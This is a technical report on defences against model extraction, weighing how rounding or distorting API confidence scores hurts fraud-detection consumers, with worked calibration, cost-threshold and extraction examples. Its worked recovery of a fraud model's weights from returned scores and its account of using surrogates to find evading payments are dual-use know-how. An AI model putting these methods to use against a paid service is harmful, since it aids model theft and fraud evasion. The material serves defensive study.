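# Model-extraction defences on API confidence scores and their cost to downstream systems such as fraud detection

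## Confidence scores, model copying and calibration

A confidence score is the probability that a machine-learning classifier assigns to one of its possible answers, for example a 4% chance that a card payment is fraudulent. Many companies sell access to classifiers through a prediction API, which receives a case from a customer's software and returns a label, a score or both, while the model stays on the company's servers. Scores make the answers more useful because they let a bank, for example, treat a payment with a 31% chance of fraud differently from one with a 1% chance, although both are probably legitimate. Scores also make the model easier to copy, because anyone who collects enough of them can train another model to produce similar scores. Security researchers call this model extraction or model stealing. The organisation that runs the API (the operator) can make copying harder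 by rounding, withholding or distorting the scores. But the legitimate customers and systems that act on the scores (the consumers) get the altered scores too, unless the operator can tell them from copiers.

### From logits to returned scores

A classifier ends its computation with one number per class, called a logit, which can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function converts the logits z₁ to z_K of K classes into K scores that lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1:

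pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The class with the highest score is the top label. With two classes, softmax reduces to the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), where z is the fraud logit minus the legitimate logit. If z is −3.18, the fraud score is 4% and the legitimate score is 96%.

Confidence scores can change a lot while the top label stays the same. Temperature scaling, a common way to correct overconfident models, multiplies every logit by the same positive number before the softmax. Halving the logits of the 4% payment raises its fraud score to 17%, and doubling them lowers it to 0.17%, but the top label is still "legitimate" in both cases. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits that always preserves the top label, and therefore the model's accuracy.

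An API's operator chooses what it returns. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, compared five machine-learning services and found that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML returned high-precision scores along with the label, while PredictionIO did not. Commercial language-model APIs still expose the log-probabilities of the most likely outputs, according to Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Caliber*, which also describes specialised classifiers behind the same kind of interface. In this report, the clean score is the one the model computed and the returned score is the one the API sends, which differs from the clean score if the operator has altered it.

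### Copying a model through its answers

Model extraction means training a copy of a model, called a surrogate, on the answers the model's API gives to queries. The copier collects inputs, sends them to the API, and trains the surrogate on the pairs of inputs and answers as if the answers were correct. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) distinguishes this from direct theft, in which an intruder takes the file that holds the model. The copier needs neither the model's weights nor its training data, and the surrogate can have a different architecture. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, found other names for the surrogate, including substitute, knockoff, copycat and clone.

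Extraction works with labels alone, but scores carry more information per query. A score shows how confident the model is in the label it gives a payment. Wang and colleagues add that when there are many classes, the full score vector shows which ones the model treats as similar, so a surrogate can learn from far fewer examples.

Some people copy models to use them for free. Tramèr and colleagues point out that once copiers have paid for enough queries to train a surrogate, they avoid the charge for any later ones, which undermines an operator that planned to recover its training costs through those charges. Other copiers want a competing product without the expense of collecting data and training from scratch. Wang and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, of coordinated campaigns to reproduce Claude's capabilities through more than 16 million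 API interactions from roughly 24,000 accounts. Although that case concerns a language model, the same commercial motive applies to fraud scorers.

Evasion is the aim that should worry a fraud team most. A fraudster with a surrogate can try altered payments on it as often as he likes, out of the operator's sight, and send the real system only those that pass. (Tramèr and colleagues also list a privacy motive, since a copied model can leak information about its training data.)

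*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes accuracy, meaning that the surrogate gives correct answers, from fidelity, meaning that it gives the same answers as the original, including the errors. Which matters more depends on the attacker's aim. A rival vendor has no use for the original's errors, but a fraudster wants to reproduce them because he is looking for payments that the detector wrongly passes. An operator who reads that a defence "reduces surrogate accuracy" should therefore ask whether it also reduces fidelity.

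### Calibration and resolution

A score's value to its user depends on two properties that are easy to confuse. One is calibration, which means that among the cases with a given score, the share that turns out positive equals the score. For example, suppose 40 of 1,000 card payments are fraudulent. A model's scores are calibrated if it gives 900 low-risk payments a score of 1% and 9 of them are fraudulent, and gives the other 100 a score of 31% and 31 of them are fraudulent.

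Now suppose the API returned 4% for all 1,000 payments. These scores are calibrated too, since 40 of the 1,000 are fraudulent, but they no longer help anyone pick out the risky payments. They have lost their resolution, the degree to which scores separate cases with different true rates.

Even good resolution leaves differences hidden among cases that share a score. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, describe a calibrated classifier that assigns some patients a 60% risk of cancer. Exactly 60% of them have it, yet the group may consist of one subgroup in which everyone is ill and another in which only 20% are. They call the resulting error grouping loss and prove that merging several scores into one can never reduce it. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, shows more generally that a forecast computed from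 another forecast has at most the resolution of the original. Any processing between the model and the API's reply can therefore at best preserve resolution.

Losing calibration does less harm than giving the same score to payments with different risks. If the API returned 10% for the low-risk payments and 40% for the high-risk ones, both scores would be wrong, but a consumer who later learned which payments were fraudulent could recalibrate them, converting 10% back to 1% and 40% to 31%. Recalibration can't separate the two groups when every payment scores 4%, because it converts equal scores to the same value.

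### Measuring the damage

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between score and outcome, with s the fraud score and y equal to 1 for fraud and 0 otherwise:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (sᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) credits Murphy, in 1973, with splitting it into three non-negative parts. In the notation of *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026), with E[Y|S] for the fraud rate among payments that share a score:

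Brier = E[(S − E[Y|S])²] − Var(E[Y|S]) + Var(Y)

The first term, reliability, is the average squared gap between a score and the fraud rate among payments given that score. Despite the name, lower is better, and zero means perfect calibration. The second term, resolution, is the variance of the fraud rate across scores, and higher is better. The last term, uncertainty, depends only on the overall fraud rate of the payments. If that rate is 4%, uncertainty is 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0384.

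Log loss penalises confident errors more heavily:

Log loss = −(1/N) × Σ [yᵢ ln sᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − sᵢ)]

Both are strictly proper, meaning that only honest probabilities achieve the best expected value. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration alone. To calculate it, an analyst sorts the cases by score into bins, usually of equal width, takes the absolute gap between the mean score and the observed rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of cases in its bin. The table gives all three measures for the 1,000 payments, along with the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen fraud has a higher score than a randomly chosen legitimate payment, with ties counting half.

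| Returned score, low-risk / high-risk | Reliability | Resolution | Brier | Log loss | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: 1% / 31% | 0 | 0.0081 | 0.0303 | 0.112 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Constant: 4% / 4% | 0 | 0 | 0.0384 | 0.168 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Shifted: 10% / 40% | 0.0081 | 0.0081 | 0.0384 | 0.178 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| Swapped: 31% / 1% | 0.0900 | 0.0081 | 0.1203 | 0.485 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Low score cut to zero: 0% / 31% | 0.0001 | 0.0081 | 0.0304 | infinite | 0.009 | 0.85 |

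Every fraud score in the table is below 50%, so the top label is "legitimate" for all 1,000 payments in all five rows, and accuracy stays at 96%. An operator who checks only labels would see no difference between the clean scores and the swapped ones, which rank the safest payments as the most dangerous. Accuracy and calibration also diverge in practice without any defence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reports that advances in network design reduced classification error but worsened calibration.

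No single quality measure is sufficient either. The constant and shifted scores have the same Brier score, but a consumer can repair only the shifted ones. The swapped scores do worst on every calibration measure but still have full resolution, so a consumer with enough known outcomes could reverse the swap. In the bottom row, the Brier score hardly changes while log loss becomes infinite, because nine frauds received a probability of exactly zero. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, considers this sensitivity a drawback of log loss, since one wrongly recorded outcome can have the same effect. In a fraud system the sensitivity is also useful, because it can reveal scores of exactly zero when the true probability of fraud is never zero.

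Lane cautions that the three-part split is meaningful only after analysts group similar scores. When every payment has a different score, as happens with high-precision output, each group contains a single payment. The resolution and uncertainty terms then cancel, and reliability equals the whole Brier score.

ECE can hide large relative errors on rare events. If a model scores payments at 0.1% and the true rate is 1%, it is wrong by a factor of ten, but the gap adds at most 0.009 to the ECE. Binning makes this worse, because ten equal-width bins put all scores from 0% to 10% together. Suppose 500 payments have a score of 1% and a fraud rate of 7%, while another 500 have a score of 7% and a fraud rate of 1%. The mean score and the overall fraud rate in the bin are both 4%, so the ECE is zero.

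*TCE* (2023) documents the problem on real data with severe class imbalance, where most predictions land in one bin and ECE can be small even when predictions deviate widely from the observed rates. Using bins with equal numbers of cases does not solve it either, because most of those bins then contain only cases from the majority class, as *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (2024) notes. Lane describes the most common form of calibration testing, which covers only the top label's score. With several classes, this leaves the less likely outcomes untested, and fraud is nearly always one of them.

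*MIRROR* (2026), a student prototype for reading chest X-rays, shows that a weak model can get good Brier and ECE scores when most findings are rare. Averaged over 14 findings, its Brier score is 0.0453 and its ECE is 0.018, but guessing each finding's frequency without looking at the image would give a Brier score of 0.0472. At the default threshold of 50%, the model never reports 11 of the 14 findings in 12,000 test images. Its scores still rank all 14 better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.83 for an enlarged heart, which it never reports. An API that returned only labels would give every patient the same answer on those 11 findings, losing everything the model had learned about them. The case is extreme because the model had very little training, but positives are also rare in fraud detection.

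### What operators do to the scores

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.defences.postprocessor* module, part of an open-source security library, contains five ready-made defences that an operator can place between the model and the API's reply:

- Rounded rounds each score to a fixed number of decimal places.
- HighConfidence returns only scores that reach a minimum value.
- ClassLabels replaces the scores with the predicted class.
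- ReverseSigmoid adds a distortion that depends on the score itself.
- GaussianNoise adds a random number from a normal distribution to each score.

Researchers have proposed more selective methods. *Let Them Steal* (2026) describes prediction poisoning, which picks the change to the scores that turns the surrogate's training furthest from its proper direction. *Caliber* adds noise to the logits only for accounts the operator suspects of copying.

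All of them face the same conflict, because the scores that inform the consumer can also train a surrogate model. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, call the trade-off between usefulness and security critical, and *Let Them Steal* concludes that output distortion is hard to deploy where quality matters because it harms honest users. If the API returns 4% for every payment, neither a copier nor the bank can learn which payments are risky. Milder changes may not harm both equally. A copier can combine imperfect answers from thousands of different queries, but a bank has to decide on each payment using the one score it received. A small error harms the bank most when the unaltered score is close to its threshold for declining a payment.

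## How a fraud system turns a score into a decision

A merchant or bank can depend on an API's confidence score in two ways. It may send each payment to a fraud-scoring vendor and act on the score, for example by declining the payment if the score is too high. Or it may run its own fraud model and use another API's score as an input. That score might come from an identity-document check, a comparison of a selfie with a passport photo, or a text classifier applied to a payment message.

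A business that acts directly on a vendor's score has to know what chance of fraud the score represents. A fraud model that takes the score as an input can learn this from past payments, so any scale works as long as it stays the same. Problems start when the vendor begins altering scores after a bank has trained its model. Suppose the model has learned that a face-match score below 0.90 triples the odds of fraud, and a customer's unaltered score is 0.93. If the API returns 0.89 instead, the model's estimate of the chance of fraud for a payment could rise from 1.4% to 4.1%. The bank's fraud team may not notice for a while, because its own model hasn't changed and the face match is only one of perhaps hundreds of inputs.

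### Declines, reviews and forecasts

In *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2017), Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues describe a fraud system modelled on the one their industrial partner runs. The payment terminal checks the PIN, the card's status and the balance, and simple if-then rules block requests that are clearly fraudulent. The system authorises everything else, and a statistical model then estimates each authorised payment's probability of fraud. Investigators contact the cardholders behind the riskiest payments. They can check only a few alerts a day, so the paper defines the alerts as the k highest-scoring payments, where k is the number they can check.

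A ranked queue of this kind needs scores in the right order, but they don't have to be calibrated. *Explainable and Adaptive Machine Learning for Fraud Risk Detection* (2026) reports that Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve from scores to known outcomes, improved a fraud model's Brier score and left its AUROC unchanged. The scaling would not have changed the order of the investigators' queue.

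Tied scores do more damage to a queue. In *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a benchmark of fraud detection for AI agents that spend money, the detector was meant to block at most 1% of legitimate sessions. So many of these sessions shared the highest score that the only cut-off certain to stay within that limit would have blocked nothing. The benchmark therefore allowed the detector to exceed the limit, and in three runs it blocked 0.9%, 1.9% and 1.5% of legitimate sessions.

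Sorting by probability also ignores the money at stake. A $2,000 payment with a 4% chance of fraud has a larger expected loss than a $60 payment with a 17.7% chance. A team that sorts by expected loss multiplies each score by the payment amount. Distorted scores can change the resulting order, so this team does need calibrated scores.

Automatic declines also need calibrated scores, at least near the decision threshold, because the bank sets that threshold from its costs and compares each score with it. Extra authentication, such as a one-time code, needs calibrated scores for the same reason. A bank can require it when a payment looks too risky to accept outright but not risky enough to decline.

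Finance teams forecast fraud losses, or set money aside for them, by multiplying each accepted payment's score by the possible loss and adding up the results. For 10,000 payments of $400 with an average score of 0.2% and a loss of $420 per fraud, the forecast is $8,400. If every score were 0.1 percentage points too high, the forecast would be $4,200 too high. Errors that cancel out do not affect the forecast. Giving every payment the same score of 0.2% would also produce the same total, even though the scores would no longer rank the payments by risk.

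Only a downstream system that follows the vendor's label needs neither calibrated scores nor an accurate ranking. But with two classes, that label changes when the score crosses 50%, a threshold hardly any bank would choose.

### The decision threshold

Let p be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, c_FN the cost of a missed fraud (a false negative) and c_FP the cost of a false decline (a false positive). Accepting the payment costs p × c_FN on average, and declining it costs (1 − p) × c_FP. Declining is therefore cheaper when

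p × c_FN > (1 − p) × c_FP

and the two costs are equal at the decision threshold:

p* = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

Suppose a false decline costs a bank $15 in lost business and goodwill, and a missed fraud costs it the amount of the payment plus $20 for handling the case. A missed fraud on a $400 payment then costs $420, so the threshold for declining the payment is 15/435, or 3.45%. For a $60 payment, it is 15/95, or 15.8%. The bank should therefore decline a $400 payment with a 4% chance of fraud but accept a $60 payment with the same score.

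Now consider five $400 payments with clean scores of 0.01%, 1.4%, 4%, 17.7% and 60%, and assume that these scores are the true probabilities.

| Clean score | Average cost of accepting | Average cost of declining | Cheaper decision | Extra cost of the wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $0.04 | $15.00 | Accept | $14.96 |
| 1.4% | $5.88 | $14.79 | Accept | $8.91 |
| 4% | $16.80 | $14.40 | Decline | $2.40 |
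| 17.7% | $74.34 | $12.34 | Decline | $62.00 |
| 60% | $252.00 | $6.00 | Decline | $246.00 |

The last column shows the difference between the two average costs, |435p − 15| dollars. If the bank makes the cheaper decision each time, the five payments together cost it $38.67 on average. Accepting all five would cost $349.06, and declining all five would cost $62.53.

An altered score costs this bank money only if the change moves it across the threshold. Raising the 17.7% score to 60% changes nothing, because the bank declines the payment either way. Lowering the 4% score to 3% costs $2.40, because the bank then approves a payment it would have declined.

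Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the threshold in a more general form, which allows correct decisions to have costs or benefits as well:

p* = (c₁₀ − c₀₀) / (c₁₀ − c₀₀ + c₀₁ − c₁₁)

The first index is the decision (1 for decline) and the second is the truth (1 for fraud), so c₁₀ is the cost of declining a legitimate payment. In Elkan's card example, declining a fraudulent payment is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud, and declining a legitimate one costs $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. For a $400 payment, the threshold is 28/448, or 6.25%. The threshold never drops below about 2%, because the 2% that the bank forgoes by declining a legitimate payment grows with the payment. With the illustrative costs above, the threshold approaches zero for very large payments.

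If reviewers can check a doubtful payment, the bank needs two thresholds. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) derives them for calibrated scores and reviewers who never make mistakes. When a review costs c_man and is cheap enough to be worthwhile, the bank should accept payments with a fraud probability below c_man/c_FN, decline those above 1 − c_man/c_FP, and review everything in between. With a $5 review, the thresholds for a $400 payment are 1.2% and 66.7%, so all but the safest of the five payments would go to a reviewer. Real reviewers make mistakes, which narrows the range worth sending to them. The table assumes the bank can only accept or decline.

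A consumer who doesn't trust the scores as probabilities can instead try every possible cut-off on past payments and keep the one with the lowest total cost. *SecureBank* (2025) does this with a cost of 1 for a false alarm and 50 for a missed fraud. The best cut-off produced 34 false alarms and 13 missed frauds, for a total cost of 34 + 13 × 50 = 684. This method requires knowing which past payments were fraudulent, but the scores don't need to be calibrated. However, a single cut-off suits a single ratio of costs, and in card fraud the ratio changes with the payment amount. For this reason, the documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, gives an example with fixed costs and then one on card fraud, where the cost depends on each payment.

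### Why the useful scores lie far below 50%

The threshold is 50% only if a false decline costs as much as a missed fraud. With the illustrative costs, it is 15/(amount + 35), which is below 43% even for the smallest payment and about 0.7% for a $2,000 one. *From Prediction to Decision* (Golgoon, Domeniconi and colleagues, 2026), a U.S. Bank study, uses different costs but arrives at a similar range. Its formula gives a threshold of 4.9% for payments with the highest stakes and 7.2% for those with half as much at stake.

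Because fraud is rare, fraud scores are low. Golgoon and colleagues test their model on simulated card payments, of which 0.11% are fraudulent. The average of calibrated scores equals the fraud rate, so at most 0.22% of these payments could have a score of 50% or more. There are about 900 legitimate payments for every fraud, so a payment's score reaches 50% only if its details are about 900 times as common among frauds as among legitimate payments. For a score of 3.45%, a factor of 32 is enough.

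The illustrative thresholds fall from 20% for a $40 payment to 1% for a payment of about $1,500. An error of three percentage points in a score within that range can reverse the decision without changing the top label, while the same error in a score of 90% would not affect the decision.

### What a returned score stands for

The threshold formula works only with probabilities, and a fraud score may not be one. A score from 0 to 100 could be a percentage, a rank or a points total. In the system that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, investigators write some scoring rules by hand and choose the scores. An example is a rule that gives 0.95 to a payment made less than an hour after another one on a different continent. The 0.95 reflects how suspicious an investigator finds this pattern, and the actual share of fraud among such payments could be much lower.

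Some systems tie the score to the false-alarm rate, which is the share of legitimate payments they flag. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026) presents a method that adjusts scores so that a given threshold always produces the same false-alarm rate, even after the bank replaces the model. In a test on 284,807 European card payments, 492 of them fraudulent, the model caught 83% of the fraud while flagging 0.1% of the legitimate payments. At those rates, about 59% of the flagged payments would be fraudulent. If fraud became ten times rarer and both rates stayed the same, only about one flagged payment in eight would be fraudulent. The score would still correspond to the same false-alarm rate, but a bank that read it as the probability of fraud would decline too many customers.

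*Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026) notes that investigators and automated systems may mistake a model's score for the true likelihood of wrongdoing, even though random forests, a common type of model, are often miscalibrated.

A consumer can compare a vendor's scores with known outcomes, but those may be scarce where they matter most. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) evaluates a model that looks for money mules, people who pass stolen money through their accounts. It reports an expected calibration error of 0.079 over four weeks and describes this as acceptable, but it does not interpret scores below 0.8 because too few of those cases had known outcomes. That may be good enough for a team that investigates only the highest scores. A bank that declines $400 payments scored above 3.45% needs to know whether about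 4% of payments scored at 4% are fraudulent, and an average error of 0.079 is more than twice its threshold.

Card-fraud systems learn the outcomes of payments with low scores because cardholders dispute charges they don't recognise. But Dal Pozzolo and colleagues point out that these outcomes arrive late. The system counts an undisputed payment as legitimate only after a waiting period, for example a month, and some of those payments are frauds that nobody noticed.

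### What good probabilities are worth in card fraud

Fraud scores often need correcting even when the operator has no defence in place. Since fraud is rare, developers commonly discard most of the legitimate payments from the training data, a step called undersampling. The model then learns from data in which fraud is common, so its scores are too high. In 2015, Dal Pozzolo and others described this as the warping effect of undersampling. If developers keep a fraction β of the legitimate payments, the odds of fraud implied by the scores are 1/β times too high. The following formula, a special case of one that Elkan proved, converts an undersampled score s back into a probability:

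p = βs / (βs + 1 − s)

Correa Bahnsen, Stojanovic and colleagues measured the value of this correction in *Cost Sensitive Credit Card Fraud Detection using Bayes Minimum Risk* (2013). A large European card processor gave them data on 750,000 payments from 2012, of which 0.467% were fraudulent. They trained models on payments from January to October and tested them on 125,000 from November and December, including 600 frauds worth €148,562. Checking a flagged payment with the cardholder cost €2.50, and missing a fraud cost its full amount, so a bank should flag a payment when the probability of fraud exceeds €2.50 divided by the payment amount, or about 0.6% for a €400 payment.

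The researchers had undersampled the training data until half of it was fraud. A model trained on that data should give a payment with a 1% chance of fraud a score of about 68%. The table gives the total cost on the test payments for each type of model and each way of using its scores.

| Decision rule | Random forest | Logistic regression | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag above 50% | €47,669 | €59,157 | €57,726 |
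| Flag above the cheapest cut-off in the training data | €45,504 | €87,127 | €57,888 |
| Threshold based on the amount, uncorrected scores | €58,165 | €45,472 | €56,176 |
| Threshold based on the amount, corrected scores | €36,634 | €48,915 | €56,551 |

For the random forest, applying the right formula to inaccurate probabilities gave worse results than a crude 50% rule. Correcting the scores reduced the cost by 37%, to the lowest in the table. With corrected scores, the forest caught fewer frauds than it did with the fitted cut-off (its recall was almost 25% lower), but it saved more money because it caught the large ones.

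The correction didn't help the other models. It made logistic regression somewhat more expensive and hardly affected the decision tree. The formula removes only the distortion that undersampling causes, so a model whose scores are wrong for other reasons may not improve. The comparison also rests on 600 frauds from one processor over two months, so a few large frauds could shift the totals noticeably. Correa Bahnsen and colleagues explain the jump to €87,127 as overfitting, meaning that the cut-off suited the training payments too closely and failed on new ones.

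A year later, Correa Bahnsen, Stojanovic and colleagues (2014) tested two calibration methods in *Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection with Calibrated Probabilities* and again found that calibrated scores reduced fraud losses. When decisions relied on probabilities, training on all the payments worked significantly better than undersampling. The card processor that supplied the data was then adding the method to its own fraud system. Researchers are still studying how to recalibrate scores after undersampling, and *Using Platt's Scaling for Calibration After Undersampling* (2025) examines the limitations of the most popular method.

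Golgoon and colleagues use a threshold on calibrated probabilities as their baseline. On 24.4 million synthetic card payments by 2,000 simulated customers, it closed 70% of the gap to an oracle that knows every outcome. Training the model further to maximise money saved instead of predictive accuracy raised this to 76%. The gain was small, worth about $12 per 1,000 payments, but it appeared in all ten repetitions. Common ways of compensating for the rarity of fraud, such as oversampling it or giving it extra weight in training, distorted the probabilities so much that the models intervened far too often.

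The extra training needs the bank's own costs as an input. A bank with its own model can supply them, but a vendor's API serves many customers, and a score tuned to one customer's costs would mislead the others. A calibrated probability suits all of them because each can compare it with its own threshold.

### Blackwell's theorem

A returned score is a garbling of the clean score if the operator could produce it from the clean score alone, with or without a random draw. Rounding a score and adding random noise to it are both garblings. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved that someone who makes the best possible use of information never does better on average with a garbled score than with the original, whatever the losses from each decision. Conversely, if one signal is at least as useful as another for every possible set of losses, the second is a garbling of the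 first.

An API customer such as a bank can do at least as well on average with clean scores as with noisy ones. If it has a good rule for acting on noisy scores, it could add the same kind of noise to clean scores itself and apply that rule, with the same average result. Usually there is a better rule that uses the clean scores directly.

Suppose an API returns the same score for payments with a 1.4% chance of fraud and payments with a 4% chance, and that both kinds are equally common. The bank can learn from past outcomes that 2.7% of payments with this score are fraudulent. Because this is below 3.45%, the bank's best choice is to accept them all, which costs an extra $2.40 on each of the 4% payments. Recalibration doesn't help, because 2.7% is already the correct average.

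A garbling can also be harmless. If the API gave the 4% and 17.7% payments the same score, a bank that handled only $400 payments would lose nothing, since it declines both. But a merchant with $60 payments has a threshold of 15.8%, between the two scores. The merchant would see an average fraud rate of 10.9%, accept every payment with that score, and lose about $1.82 on each of the riskier ones. So an operator needs to know its customers' costs to tell whether a change is harmless.

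The theorem assumes that consumers know what each returned score means. A bank that takes miscalibrated scores at face value can gain from a defence by luck. If the API's model had the same undersampling as in the 2013 comparison, the 1.4% payment would have a score of about 75%, and the bank would wrongly decline it. A distortion that happened to push the score below 3.45% would save $8.91, though the bank could save the same amount by correcting the clean score. The theorem also doesn't cover a defence that uses more than the clean score. If the size of the distortion depended on the customer's account or payment details, the returned score could contain information that the clean score lacked.

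## What confidence scores are worth to someone copying a model

Anyone who has the confidence scores can work out the top label, so by Blackwell's theorem, a copier who makes the best use of the model's answers never does better on average with labels alone. How much the scores help depends on the model. In published experiments, copying from labels took between 4 and 100 times as many answers, except in one case where the scores made no measurable difference.

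### Solving for a model's weights

The advantage of scores is clearest for logistic regression. This type of model multiplies each of d input features by a weight, adds a constant β and passes the sum through the sigmoid function. Undoing the sigmoid converts the returned score s back into the sum:

ln(s / (1 − s)) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + β

The copier chose the inputs and received s, so only the d weights and β are unknown. Each query gives one linear equation in these d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 independent equations determine the model.

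Suppose a fraud model uses just two yes-or-no features, whether the card is foreign and whether the customer's device is new. Three queries are enough to copy it:

| Foreign card | New device | Returned score | ln(s / (1 − s)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1.4% | −4.25 |
| Yes | No | 4% | −3.18 |
| No | Yes | 17.7% | −1.54 |

The first row gives β, and subtracting β from the other two rows gives a weight of 1.08 for a foreign card and 2.72 for a new device. The copier can then calculate that a payment with both features would score 39%, without sending one. If the API returned only labels, all four payments would come back as "legitimate", and he couldn't tell this model from one that never flags anything.

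When features can take many values, a copier who sees only labels can search for the boundary between the classes. He starts with two inputs that have different labels, queries the point halfway between them and keeps the half in which the label changes. Ten queries locate a point on the boundary to within about a thousandth of the original distance. With enough of these points he can work out the weights, but only up to a common factor, because doubling every weight and β leaves all the labels unchanged. He can therefore tell which payments score above 50% but not which score above 3.45%.

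Tramèr and colleagues tested both methods in 2016. For two-class logistic regressions, they needed 41 queries on average when the API returned scores, and the copies' scores differed from the originals' by less than a billionth. At Google's price at the time, copying even the largest of these models would have cost less than ten cents. The boundary search, which Lowd and Meek had devised earlier, needed about 2,050 queries, 50 times as many. Another label-only method trained a rough surrogate, queried the inputs that the surrogate classified with the least confidence, and retrained it. After 827 queries on average, the surrogate agreed with the original on more than 99% of test inputs.

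### The attacks on Amazon and BigML

Tramèr and colleagues tested commercial services by training models in their own accounts and then copying them through the public interface. On Amazon, copying a model that recognised handwritten digits took 650 queries and cost $0.07. Copying a model that predicted income from census data took 1,485 queries and cost $0.15. Amazon had sorted the income model's numeric features into bins, so the researchers first had to find the bin edges by watching for changes in the score. Both copies matched the originals on every input tested.

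BigML let its users sell access to decision trees, which have no weights to solve for. A tree puts each input through a series of tests until it reaches a leaf, and all inputs in the same leaf get the same score. The researchers used the score to identify the leaf. They changed one feature at a time, and a change in the score meant that one of the tree's tests had given a different result. Copying a credit-risk tree with 26 leaves took 1,150 queries, and copying a 193-leaf tree based on a survey of how people like their steak took 4,013. Both copies again matched the originals on every input tested.

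The method becomes less reliable when many leaves share a score. The steak tree had only 28 distinct combinations of label and score for its 193 leaves. The researchers could still copy it fully because BigML also answered queries with some features missing, which revealed the tree's tests one level at a time. Without such queries, the copy agreed with the original on only 92% of test inputs.

Labels identify leaves even less well, since a two-class tree has only two labels. Tramèr and colleagues did not try to copy trees from labels alone, but they expected their retraining methods to work poorly on trees.

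### Why the advantage varies so much

A large neural network usually has too many weights to solve for, so someone copying it trains a surrogate model on the API's answers. If the API scores a photo 70% for cat, 25% for dog and almost nothing for lorry, the surrogate can learn that the network represents cats as more similar to dogs than to lorries. It could not learn this from the label "cat" alone. A fraud model has only two classes, so its scores show no such similarities, but they still give the model's estimate of each payment's risk.

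*Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* (Lee, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) compared scores and labels on two image collections. The first four rows of the table come from Tramèr and colleagues, and the rest come from Lee, Edwards and colleagues. The percentages show how often the copy agreed with the original.

| Model copied | With scores | With labels only | Ratio |
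|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, two classes | 41 queries (100%) | 2,050 queries (near-exact) | 50 |
| The same, with a looser target | 41 queries (100%) | 827 queries (over 99%) | 20 |
| Logistic regression, several classes | 260 queries (100%) | 26,000 queries (over 99.9%) | 100 |
| Neural network with 20 hidden units | 5,410 queries (over 99.9%) | 108,200 queries (99.2%) | 20 |
| Image network, handwritten digits (MNIST) | 300 images (97%) | 19,200 images (96%) | 64 |
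| Image network, small photos (CIFAR-10) | 4,800 queries (78%) | 19,200 queries (78%) | 4 |

The ratios do not all measure the same thing. The MNIST ratio of 64 compares the number of images the copier owned, not the number of queries, and he could send up to 50,000 queries in either case. The ratios also correspond to different levels of agreement. For two-class logistic regression, accepting a little under 1% disagreement reduces the ratio from 50 to 20.

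The value of scores also depends on the type of model. Someone copying a logistic regression can calculate its exact weights from scores, but with labels alone they can only approximate the weights more and more closely. They can't calculate the weights of a large image network from either, so scores only help them train a copy more efficiently.

A surrogate trained on labels may agree with the original model's labels as often as one trained on scores, yet reproduce its scores less accurately. On CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues trained a surrogate on 19,200 labels, and its scores still differed more from the original's than those of a surrogate trained on scores. This may not matter to a rival who sells only labels. But if a bank compares the score with its own threshold, a surrogate that agrees with the original on every label can put a payment on the wrong side of that threshold.

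### Copying image classifiers from labels today

A copier with plenty of suitable data may gain little from scores. In their *Caliber* experiments, Wang and colleagues copied a network that classified photos into 100 categories with 64.0% accuracy, querying it with 25,000 photos similar to its training data. Surrogates of the same design reached 61.0% and 60.5% accuracy in two separate training runs on unaltered scores. The researchers also give 60.5% as the ceiling for a surrogate trained on unaltered labels, so the gap between scores and labels is no larger than the gap between the two runs with scores. However, these figures are accuracies, and the researchers did not design the runs to compare scores with labels. Scores might have helped more with fewer photos.

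*Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) reviewed 44 papers on stealing image classifiers. Every one that compared confidence scores with labels alone found that scores produced better surrogates. The paper's own experiments used only labels, and tested 180 combinations of surrogate, data and query budget against each of three CIFAR-10 classifiers. In the best case, agreement with the original reached 82% with 1,000 queries and 97% with 45,000.

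That surrogate was trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photos, before it was trained on the API's answers. A smaller network without this prior training agreed with the same classifier only 48% of the time after 1,000 queries and 90% after 45,000. In 2018, Lee and colleagues needed 19,200 labels to reach 78% agreement. The attacks targeted different classifiers, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that prior training can replace much of the information a copier would otherwise get from scores.

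Suitable data also helps an attacker. When Oliynyk and colleagues queried the classifiers with generated images, a surrogate trained on 45,000 labels agreed with the classifiers only 74% to 79% of the time, even though it had already learned from ImageNet.

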